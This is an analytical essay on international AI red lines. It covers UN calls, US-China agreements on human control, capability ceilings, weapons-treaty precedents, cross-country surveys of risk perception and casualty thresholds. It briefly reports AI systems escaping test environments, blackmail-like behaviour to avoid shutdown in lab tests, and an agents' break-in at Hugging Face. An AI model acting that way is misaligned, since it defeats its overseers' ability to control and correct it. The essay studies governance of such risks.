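Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, took up the idea on 7 September 2026 in *HRC63*, his opening speech to the Human Rights Council. He urged countries that host AI or belong to its supply chains to come together around "agreed red lines", with independent verification (Türk, 2026). This group is much smaller than the UN's whole membership and includes the countries whose cooperation would matter most.

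Türk said that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, but he did not list the red lines he wanted. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, cites the Hugging Face break-in as a precedent for the first behaviour and blackmail-like behaviour in tests published by more than one lab as a precedent for the second. Some existing models may already be too powerful by Türk's standard, but he did not ask anyone to withdraw them. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that governments were meanwhile bringing competing proposals to the same council.

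On 23 November, at the end of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres asked for a multilateral framework within a year. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). These are mostly procedures for managing risk, and a state could accept all of them without prohibiting anything.

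Guterres was more specific the next day at the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common baselines for frontier systems, insisted that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. None of this binds any government. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*, so his successor will have to press states to meet the deadline.

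The United States and China have put one AI red line in writing. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published the agreement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Two months earlier, China had refused to sign a similar pledge at a military AI summit in Seoul. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* says 60 of the 100 countries present adopted that pledge. China may have objected to the forum more than the principle.

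Neither side gave up much in the Lima agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons (The Star, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). He called the agreement a good place to start.

Donald Trump and Xi have since discussed AI at three meetings. In Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The White House announced that they agreed in Washington in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also promised that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S.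 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment on these announcements. According to China's account, Xi told Trump that the two sides can continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own position and does not record Trump agreeing to it or mention military AI. Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).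 He opposed global regulation of AI on the same visit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more specific claim. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

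| Meeting | In writing | Only spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the use of nuclear weapons (both governments) | |
| Washington, September 2026 | An incident channel and a dialogue (White House); continued dialogue and joint prevention of misuse (China) | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both countries should keep AI under human control (China, as Xi's words) | "Joint guardrails" (Trump); humans involved in military decisions (Bessent) |

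A spoken understanding can still be useful, because generals in both countries may act on it and negotiators can turn it into a text later. But either government can deny or reinterpret it, and no other country can hold them to it. For now, the only red line that both have put in writing is narrow and two years old.

### Limiting capability itself

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, in which AI labs would agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a lab could pass one only by showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control.

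This proposal sets the red line at a level of capability, whatever harm it might lead to. Governments could accept the same ceiling even if one worried about pathogens, another about unemployment and a third about its hold on power. But a ceiling would also block benefits, such as medical research that a more capable system could do, and it would not stop harmful uses of weaker models, such as nudifier apps.

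A ceiling needs a measure of capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

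Perplexity is a single number that is easy to compute and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which tasks matter. But it is an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people were worse at next-token prediction than even fairly small models of the time. AI therefore passed humans on this measure years before it could do most office jobs. The labs would have to choose how far beyond human performance to set the threshold, with no natural stopping point.

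Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can make it far better at writing software or running experiments without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expects a cap on perplexity to push labs towards more reinforcement learning. He also thinks the measure is easy to game. A lab could presumably stay within the limit on the test passages while its model became more dangerous in other ways.

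Kaplan's objections to perplexity are convincing, but some other measure, or several together, might still work. The larger difficulty is that Altman and Brockman addressed labs, whereas a common red line has to bind every country. A pact between American labs would leave Chinese developers free to exceed the limit, and Beijing has reason to distrust a limit that its American competitors designed. The proposal would also let a lab with adequate safeguards pass each limit, which makes it closer to HSE's idea of an intolerable risk than to a strict red line.

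### Three treaties that ban weapons

Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines as precedents. Each treaty bans a whole type of weapon, but states agreed to them for different reasons and have complied with some better than others.

President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969. They added little to the power of a country with nuclear weapons, and a poorer state could copy them cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Agreement was easier because the treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992.

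The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is much stricter. Members declare their stockpiles and open chemical plants to international inspectors. They also restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. American chemical companies stood to lose exports if the United States did not join, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The market access rule in the Beijing statement would work on the same principle as the convention's trade restrictions.

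Canada and like-minded states drew up the 1997 landmine treaty with campaigners, outside the UN forum where any major military power could have blocked it. They quickly got a clear ban, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. HSE had noted that war can change what a country tolerates, but these countries changed their position while still at peace.

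The main lesson for AI is that major powers give up weapons they can do without. Neither the United States nor China gains much from a model that helps amateurs make a virus, so they should be able to agree to ban that capability. Recursive self-improvement would be much harder to ban, because a government that believes it is in a race may see faster AI research as the way to win.

The treaties' ways of separating peaceful from hostile work don't transfer easily to AI. Inspectors can ask why a laboratory has so much anthrax, but a developer sells the same model to vaccine researchers and, unknowingly, to a would-be attacker. Jackson and colleagues point to a closer precedent in the life sciences, the rules on "dual-use research of concern", which they consider the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for capabilities that could enable mass harm. The rules grew out of the Fink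 Report, an American report that identified kinds of experiments that need special review, such as making a vaccine ineffective. However, reviewers may let an experiment go ahead, so the thresholds trigger scrutiny but don't prohibit the work.

Compliance is hard to check once a model has been trained, because a thief can carry its weights away on a few drives and no inspector can prove that a copy doesn't exist. But the largest training runs need huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a small biological laboratory.

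### What "human control" forbids

Nearly every government and company now wants humans to stay in control of AI. Sceptics object that they can all agree on this because each of them means something different by "in control".

Bessent's own remarks illustrate the problem. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decisions AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Suppose an officer orders a swarm of drones to clear a valley and lets the drones choose whom to shoot. The first version seems to forbid this because no human decides on the individual targets, but the second may allow it if clearing one valley is not a major action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither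 side has explained how the understanding would work.

Official policies confirm that the two countries have meant different things. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each target. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. A weapon had to meet several criteria at once, including that nobody could stop it after launch and that it could expand its own abilities by learning. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban would not affect most military drones. The question is already a practical one. Türk told the Human Rights Council of reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and that Ukraine had field-tested such weapons too.

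Outside the military, "control" is at least as vague. The red lines on self-improvement depend on human approval, but a manager at an AI company could approve a month of automated research with one click and understand little of what the system did. The U.S. and Chinese governments have had the same problem with other phrases, such as "strategic stability," which they agreed to in May 2026 without defining it the same way, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. Xi was still using the phrase in Shenzhen.

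The objection is strong against a general promise of "human control", but weaker against a red line that names a particular decision. "Only a human may order the use of a nuclear weapon" leaves room for argument about how far the human may rely on AI advice, but both governments would recognise an automatic launch as a violation. The landmine treaty is similarly precise. It bans mines that go off when a person steps on them or comes near, but allows mines that a soldier sets off by remote control. This rule turned a concern about weapons that kill without a human decision into a feature that an inspector can check.

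Governments can also make vague wording more precise after they have signed an agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and members disagreed about how far this exception went. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in a gas that killed more than a hundred hostages. In 2021 members decided by 85 votes to 10, over Russia's opposition and with many abstaining, that the exception does not cover spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system. They could do this because the treaty had given them a text to interpret and a body in which to vote, both of which are missing from the understanding that Bessent described.

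## Whether societies disagree about the worst harms

Countries are only likely to agree on red lines if they object to roughly the same things. The Frontier Model Forum thinks they do, at least for the catastrophic risks on its short list. The Berkeley researchers expect each society to bring its own perspective to the choice of red lines. Both sides have examples, partly because people can disagree about the worst harms in several ways.

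Countries may disagree about which harms to list. China's rules on generated content, for instance, cover harm to the country's image, but no large American developer's framework does.

Societies may also list the same harms but rank them differently. A regulator that has the resources to test models thoroughly for cyberattacks or for discrimination, but not for both, has to decide which is worse.

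Even societies that agree on the list of harms and their ranking may disagree about how much of each harm is too much. Britain and the Netherlands both limit the risk of death that a chemical plant may impose on its neighbours, but they set the limit at different levels.

Some apparent disagreements about values are really about facts. Suppose one government thinks a model has a 1% chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and another puts the chance at one in a million. They may reach opposite decisions about the model even though neither would accept a 1% chance. Better evidence could lead these two governments to agree, but it wouldn't resolve a disagreement between governments that differ in how much risk they accept.

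### Why groups fear different things

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known cultural explanation in their book *Risk and Culture* (1982). Nobody can worry about everything, so every community has to select some dangers for attention. Douglas and Wildavsky claimed that communities select the ones that threaten their way of life, or that they can blame on people who break their rules. One of their examples was the Lele, a people in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele suffered from many tropical diseases but worried mainly about three other real dangers, lightning, infertility and bronchitis, which they connected with wrongdoing.

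The theory seems to fit AI lists well, but it could fit almost any list after the fact. It can explain why the Chinese government, which prizes social order, lists subversion, and why digital rights groups, which distrust concentrated power, list mass surveillance. But if China had left subversion out, someone could have explained that a confident state has no need to fear it. The theory also did poorly when psychologists tested it with questionnaires. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish critic, found that people's cultural outlook usually explained a tenth or less of the differences in how risky they thought things were.

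In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and other psychologists in Oregon asked 76 people, members of a local women's civic group and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. Slovic later showed that dread and unfamiliarity explained much of the pattern in such ratings. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The civic group ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, but a group of experts ranked it 20th, because the experts' judgements were closer to each hazard's annual death toll.

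An AI system that escapes human control would score high on both qualities, and an engineered virus would at least inspire dread. An unfair loan decision would probably score low on both. This work therefore gives some reason to expect people in many countries to rank the short list's risks near the top. Its main weakness is that the researchers analysed average ratings, often from small American groups. Averages can explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but they explain little about why one person fears nuclear power more than another does. When researchers compared Hungarians with Americans in the 1980s, they found broadly similar dimensions, but the Hungarians rated most hazards as less risky.

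Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to form the beliefs about danger that suit the groups they belong to, a theory he calls cultural cognition. In a survey of about 1,500 American adults that he and his colleagues reported in 2012, the people who knew most about science and were best with numbers were the most divided over climate change. If disagreement came from ignorance, they should have agreed most. Sander van der Linden, a psychologist, objects that Kahan's measures of culture largely repeat political ideology under another name, so the theory comes close to explaining political disagreement by political disagreement. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States, where climate change is an unusually partisan subject.

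These theories give little reason to expect opinion to differ between countries. Dread depends on the hazard itself, wherever people encounter it. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote largely about a quarrel within the United States over pollution and nuclear power, and Kahan's rival groups live in the same towns. If they are right, a national list may reflect which group won the domestic argument.

### Are some societies simply more cautious?

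Two comparisons of American and European regulation cast doubt on the common view that Europeans are cautious and Americans take risks, which would otherwise largely explain the EU's longer list of AI harms. David Vogel, in *The politics of precaution*, found that American rules on health, safety and the environment were stricter from 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have been stricter since then. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, concluded that neither side was more precautionary across the board.

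Whether Europe or the United States looks more cautious depends largely on which cases a researcher picks. Europe appears more cautious about genetically modified food and hormones in beef, but the United States appears more cautious in its rules for keeping mad cow disease out of donated blood.

Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, avoided this problem by choosing risks at random. They combined every list of risks they could find, from 252 sources, into 2,878 distinct risks, ranging from police work to nuclear power. They then drew 100 and scored whether Europe or the United States had regulated each more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. Averaged over all 100, the difference was not significant. They found some evidence that Europe became modestly more cautious relative to the United States after about 1990, which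 gives Vogel weak support. Trends varied between risks, and the most common pattern was no change in which side was more cautious. Wiener and others later edited a book on the same question, and Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, summarise its conclusion as an "occasional and selective" use of precaution on both sides of the Atlantic.

A random sample gives an obscure workplace hazard the same weight as nuclear power, so Vogel could still be right about the risks that voters care about most. The sample also came from English-language sources, most of them about the United States. We can't learn much about China or Nigeria from a comparison of two rich, democratic trading partners.

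Even so, this is good evidence against explaining a strict AI law by national temperament. Wiener and Rogers found that none of five possible causes, including public perceptions of risk, legal systems and trade protectionism, fully explained the transatlantic differences. They concluded that the context of the particular risk mattered more than broad differences between the two systems. The same may be true of AI. The EU has banned social scoring, but California named large AI-assisted thefts and murders in a law on frontier models.

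### How eight countries rank the same harms

A more direct way to compare societies is to give people in each one the same list of harms. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) did this in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, with 1,696 adult Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Their list had 66 kinds of online content, from terrorism to clickbait. Each participant judged a random half, so each kind got about 100 ratings per country.

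Participants named a fine, with no upper limit, for the person who posted the content, and an amount Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to measure severity. By this measure, Americans considered images of child exploitation almost 15 times as severe as clickbait. When the same Americans rated how upsetting each was on a five-point scale, the ratio was less than two. Most surveys about AI use similarly short scales, so they may understate how much worse people consider the worst harms.

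Jiang and colleagues then compared the countries' rankings in pairs, using a correlation that equals 1 if two countries rank the harms identically and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. The lowest figure was 0.63, for Egypt and Vietnam, and the highest was 0.89, for India and the Philippines. These rankings are fairly similar, but the researchers emphasised the differences and argued against a single set of rules for the whole world. Their argument has some support, because for 18 of the 66 harms, the highest and lowest rankings were at least 33 places apart.

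Countries agreed most about the harms at the top and bottom and least about those in the middle, such as the sale of marijuana. The Forum's risks would presumably be at the top, but the agreement there is weaker support for the Forum than it seems, because the pattern is partly arithmetic. A harm can average close to first place only if every country ranks it near first, but it can average 33rd either because every country ranks it 33rd or because half rank it near the top and half near the bottom. Chance also affects the middle more. On the curve the researchers fitted to the American answers, neighbouring harms differ in severity by only about 3%, and 100 ratings are too few to put such close scores in a reliable order.

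The largest gaps are less likely to be due to chance. Countries' rankings of the sexualisation of minors differed by up to 45 places, with Vietnamese and Indonesian participants ranking it relatively low. On the American curve, 45 places correspond to almost a fourfold difference in severity. Participants in different countries may have pictured different things when they read the translated scenario, and the same could happen with a phrase like "loss of control".

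Countries with similar governments did not always have similar rankings. Vietnam is a one-party state, but its ranking was closest to that of Indonesia, a democracy. The American ranking was closest to Brazil's. A government's list of harms may therefore poorly reflect what its citizens fear.

The study does not show how much harm people consider too much. Currencies and ideas of a large fine vary, so the researchers rescaled each person's answers to the same range. This made the rankings comparable, but it made someone who would fine everything heavily look the same as someone who would fine everything lightly. The list also included no AI harms or weapons of mass destruction, and nobody in China or Europe took part. Another study, *Perceived Severity of Cyberbullying*, did include Europeans in its sample of 1,964 adolescents from Italy, Germany, Estonia and Turkey, but its subject was even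 narrower.

### What surveys about AI measure

Surveys of attitudes to AI are much larger, but their questions are vaguer. KPMG (2025) and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 68% were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried, so at least 29% were both. In advanced economies 39% trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones.

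Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited, as New Space Economy (2026) reports.

The British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported the results in June. Just over a third of respondents put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, more than chose immigration or energy security. Their most common fears included losing jobs, losing human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026),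 which draws on several surveys in more than 30 countries, also finds more optimism in Southeast Asia than in North America or Europe.

These surveys can't show that Americans would set stricter limits on AI than Nigerians would, because most of them ask about the overall balance of opportunity and risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, uses a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". A teacher in Lagos who expects AI to transform her school might answer 2 and still want the government to ban any model that could help someone make a virus. Her answer depends on the benefits she expects, whereas an intolerable risk, in HSE's sense, is one that benefits can't justify.

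How much people worry also depends on how bad a harm would be and how likely and close it seems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that misinformation, job losses and data privacy worry people more than threats to civilisation do. Many people probably think extinction won't happen, or prefer not to think about it, so these results don't show that they consider unemployment the worse harm.

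Experts' concerns also differ from their own severity ratings. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in three rounds between September and November 2025, showing them one another's answers and reasons after each round. The specialists estimated how severe the harm from 24 AI risks would be over five years, each rating only the risks they knew about. Every specialist also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among these top concerns but 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more striking, or may care about things that the severity scale doesn't measure.

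The panel also disagreed a good deal about priorities. The most common top concern was the combined category of weapons and cyberattacks, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it. Concentration of power followed with 23.5%, and disinformation with 22.1%. The experts came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, which means much of this disagreement must be among people from fairly similar societies. Differences between national rankings are therefore weak evidence of cultural disagreement.

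Saeri and colleagues' severity scale involves a value judgement, because it treats more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy as equally "catastrophic". Someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship would be far worse than a million deaths would need a different scale, which might change the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these levels may not be equivalent. They also note that many frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable", but they did not ask the experts what chance they would accept themselves.

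*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, comes closest to asking the public what is unacceptable. Participants responded to the statement that machines must never decide about life and death without human control. The word "never" makes this a red line, but it covers only one use of AI. The survey combined other dangers (job losses, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats) into one score. British participants averaged 5.39 out of 7, which doesn't show whether they consider any of the four unacceptable.

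Some people may object most strongly to uses of AI that no developer includes in its risk categories. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, mentions a Japanese study whose participants opposed using AI to raise children or care for people. A survey that offered only the developers' categories would miss these objections.

### What governments and companies write down

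Researchers can also compare official texts. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) appears to be the first systematic attempt to do this across jurisdictions. It identifies 314 specific risks, sorted into 45 broader categories, from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. The total partly reflects the counting method, because 132 of the risks come from combining each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, and each discriminatory activity with each protected characteristic.

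All three governments had written about privacy, discrimination, automated decisions, and systems that operate unsafely on their own. The paper counts seven shared categories but names ten, perhaps because it lists some closely related ones separately. It presents the overlap as a sign of global consensus.

Other categories appeared in only one place. China's texts included disrupting social order. The American text, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, included harm to workers' rights and working conditions. The EU addressed AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation.

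The companies' policies seem to follow the laws of the countries where they operate. Among the nine companies, only DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, prohibited disrupting social order, and their policies covered more than 90% of the categories in China's rules for generative AI. A company's list of prohibitions is therefore weak evidence of what its staff or customers think. Similarities among American companies' lists might likewise partly reflect shared lawyers and regulators.

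A text can also mention a category without giving it much legal force. The EU's texts mentioned 23 of the 45 categories, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven. The others appeared in explanatory passages or in general data protection law. The American order mostly gave instructions to federal agencies, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the American part of the comparison is out of date. Lists can also grow quickly. In 2024 only one of the nine companies, Stability AI, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity, and by 2026 the EU had banned AI systems for making it.

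For the debate about intolerable risk, the main limitation is that the AIR researchers left out the companies' frontier safety frameworks, because they wanted to compare what companies forbid their users to do with what governments forbid. The three jurisdictions' agreement on privacy and discrimination therefore does not show whether they also agree on pathogens or loss of control.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison for newer laws and more countries. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses the same categories to test how safely models respond, but doesn't compare the texts again. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which supplied the 24 risks for Saeri and colleagues, is much larger, with 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. But it was built to merge the frameworks into one scheme, so it is of limited use for finding differences between countries.

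### Where countries agree, harm by harm

Evidence of agreement is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, which appear in treaties, the Seoul ministers' statement, China's safety framework and almost every developer's list. No government publicly argues that people should be free to use AI to start an epidemic. Governments may still disagree about how much help a model can give before the risk becomes intolerable.

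Nuclear weapons are a more complicated case because several states have them and consider their own legitimate. Governments agree that private groups should not get them, but agree less about which states may have them. A rule that forbade a model to help any government with a nuclear weapon would therefore be much more controversial than a rule against helping terrorists get one.

Loss of control is also on the lists of governments that otherwise have little in common, and many participants in the Public First poll described scenarios in which AI "takes control". Much of the remaining disagreement seems to be about whether this will happen, since people who call it science fiction rarely say they would welcome it. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed more over AI misalignment, meaning systems that pursue goals people did not intend, than over harms that have already occurred,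 such as cybercrime. Evidence such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face could narrow this factual disagreement, but it won't settle what the Chinese Communist Party means by "control".

By 2024 the EU, the US and China had all written about privacy and discrimination risks, which weakens the Forum's suggestion that risks outside its short list might lack common ground because cultures perceive them differently. Developers may still have good reasons to leave these two risks out of their frameworks, but they can't say the risks lack international recognition.

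Governments differ more over whom these protections cover and whom they restrain. The AIR researchers found 20 protected characteristics across the texts they read, including caste, pregnancy and occupation, and policies varied in which ones they named. A law may also stop a company from selling someone's location while allowing the police to track the same person. Two countries can therefore both list privacy and still disagree about most of the cases that would reach a court.

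Political speech is the clearest case of disagreement about the category itself, and democracies disagree about it with each other as well as with China. But the known differences are between laws, and it is unknown whether Chinese and American citizens differ as much as their governments do, because people in China can't safely say that their government's censorship goes too far.

### A survey that could settle more

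Better evidence would come from asking representative samples in perhaps a dozen countries, including China, India, Nigeria and some European ones, about concrete cases. "An AI system copies itself to computers its owner cannot reach" is less open to interpretation than "loss of control". The cases should include harms from the broad and national lists, such as a biased hiring tool and a chatbot that criticises the government. Participants should also be able to add other harms, in case the researchers have overlooked something like the Japanese objection to AI child care.

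For each case, participants would first say whether a government should forbid it regardless of the benefits. They would then see several pairs of cases and choose the worse one in each, which gives a ranking without asking anyone for a numerical rating.

To find out how much risk people will accept, the researchers would have to state the odds. They might describe a model that will cure a common disease but has a one in a million chance of causing an epidemic, then raise the chance until the participant rejects the model. Because everyone would be considering the same odds, differences in their answers would mostly reflect values rather than beliefs about the technology. Fischhoff and colleagues did something similar in 1978, when they asked people how much safer various activities would have to become to be acceptable. People are bad at reasoning about tiny probabilities, so the exact figures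 would be unreliable, but large differences between countries would still be informative.

Respondents need more protection when asked about political speech, and a list experiment can provide it. Researchers give half the participants four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as that chatbots should be free to criticise the government. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive one, though no individual has said so. The method needs large samples, and in China it would probably also need official permission.

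The researchers should then compare differences between countries with differences within them. If two people chosen at random from India disagree almost as often as an Indian and a Brazilian do, neither country has a single set of values on which to base its list. If nearly everyone in every country refuses help with an epidemic at any odds, the Forum is right about that risk. The same survey could still find that Egyptians and Americans set quite different limits on privacy, which would support separate privacy thresholds without weakening the case for a common rule on pathogens.

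## How much harm is too much

Nobody has run such a survey, so legislators and companies have had to choose their own limits, which differ widely even for harms that almost everyone agrees belong on the list. In California, an incident with 51 deaths or serious injuries can count as catastrophic, whereas OpenAI's framework covers harm to thousands.

### The figures in current texts

The texts that give numbers usually set two thresholds, one for casualties and one for damage, and meeting either is enough. The last column of the table shows the damage divided by the casualties. The calculation uses 2,000 for "thousands", $200 billion for "hundreds of billions" and £20 billion for "tens of billions", because the texts don't give more exact figures.

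| Text | Casualties | Damage | Damage per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| xAI's risk framework (August 2025) | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $100 million |
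| UK National Risk Register (2025), "catastrophic" level | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | £20 million |
| Saeri and colleagues' survey scale, "catastrophic" level | More than a million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The British register covers national emergencies of every kind, and the Frontier Model Forum cites it as an example of how governments define a catastrophe. The Forum also quotes the American emergency agency FEMA, which gives no number and refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". Developers have no standard figure either, though the Forum suggests that frameworks are meant for economic damage on the scale of tens of billions of dollars. The state laws and xAI set their figures at a tenth of that or less.

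The figures can change without any new evidence about AI. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, then lowered the threshold to match California's.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in two senses. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the term refers to risks on the scale of threats to human existence, but in its compliance document for California it can include an incident with 51 serious injuries. A statement that Anthropic considers a catastrophic risk low therefore means different things depending on which document it comes from. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones, which would make the company's promises easier to check but would still require someone to choose the numbers.

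The 2017 NotPetya attack illustrates how far apart these texts are. Russian military hackers released the malware against Ukraine, and it spread around the world, causing damage that the White House put at about $10 billion. The same damage from an AI system would be ten times xAI's limit, but well below the British "catastrophic" level and about a twentieth of OpenAI's. The state laws are harder to apply because they count only property damage or loss, and much of NotPetya's cost was lost business.

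### Triggers, not prices

The last column of the table runs from $100,000 to $100 million. The casualty and dollar thresholds apply separately, and nobody is offering to accept deaths in exchange for money at these rates, so the range doesn't show that OpenAI values a life a thousand times more highly than Saeri and colleagues do. The casualty figures also aren't comparable, since xAI counts only deaths and California includes serious injuries.

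Regulators put a price on preventing a death when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) used about £1.65 million in 2008. In *How safe is safe enough?*, a Delft doctoral thesis on Dutch safety policy, Jongejan (2008) reports that most estimates for industrialised countries lie between €1 million and €10 million, and warns that no single value is correct.

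The column shows which limit an event would reach first. Suppose a cyberattack on a power grid does $10 million of damage for every person it kills. It would reach both of xAI's limits together, at 100 deaths and $1 billion. Under OpenAI's framework, it would reach the limit of 2,000 deaths when the damage was $20 billion, a tenth of the damage limit. On Saeri and colleagues' scale, it would reach the $100 billion damage limit at 10,000 deaths, far below the limit of one million. Whoever sets the two limits decides, perhaps without meaning to, whether the definition depends mainly on deaths or on financial damage.

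### A billion dollars in Bridgetown

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so a $1 billion loss is around 0.003% of annual output, or less than 20 minutes' worth. Barbados produces about $7 billion a year, so the same loss there would be around 14% of annual output, or more than seven weeks' worth. An equal share of the American economy would be over $4 trillion.

The same casualty figure is also a larger share of a smaller country's population. Fifty deaths in Barbados, which has about 280,000 people, would be the same share of the population as 60,000 in the United States.

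This gives some support to the Berkeley researchers' argument that a loss may be catastrophic for a poorer country when a richer one could afford the repairs. It also makes the gap between OpenAI's figure and the British government's look smaller, because $200 billion is about 0.7% of the American economy and £20 billion is about the same share of the British one.

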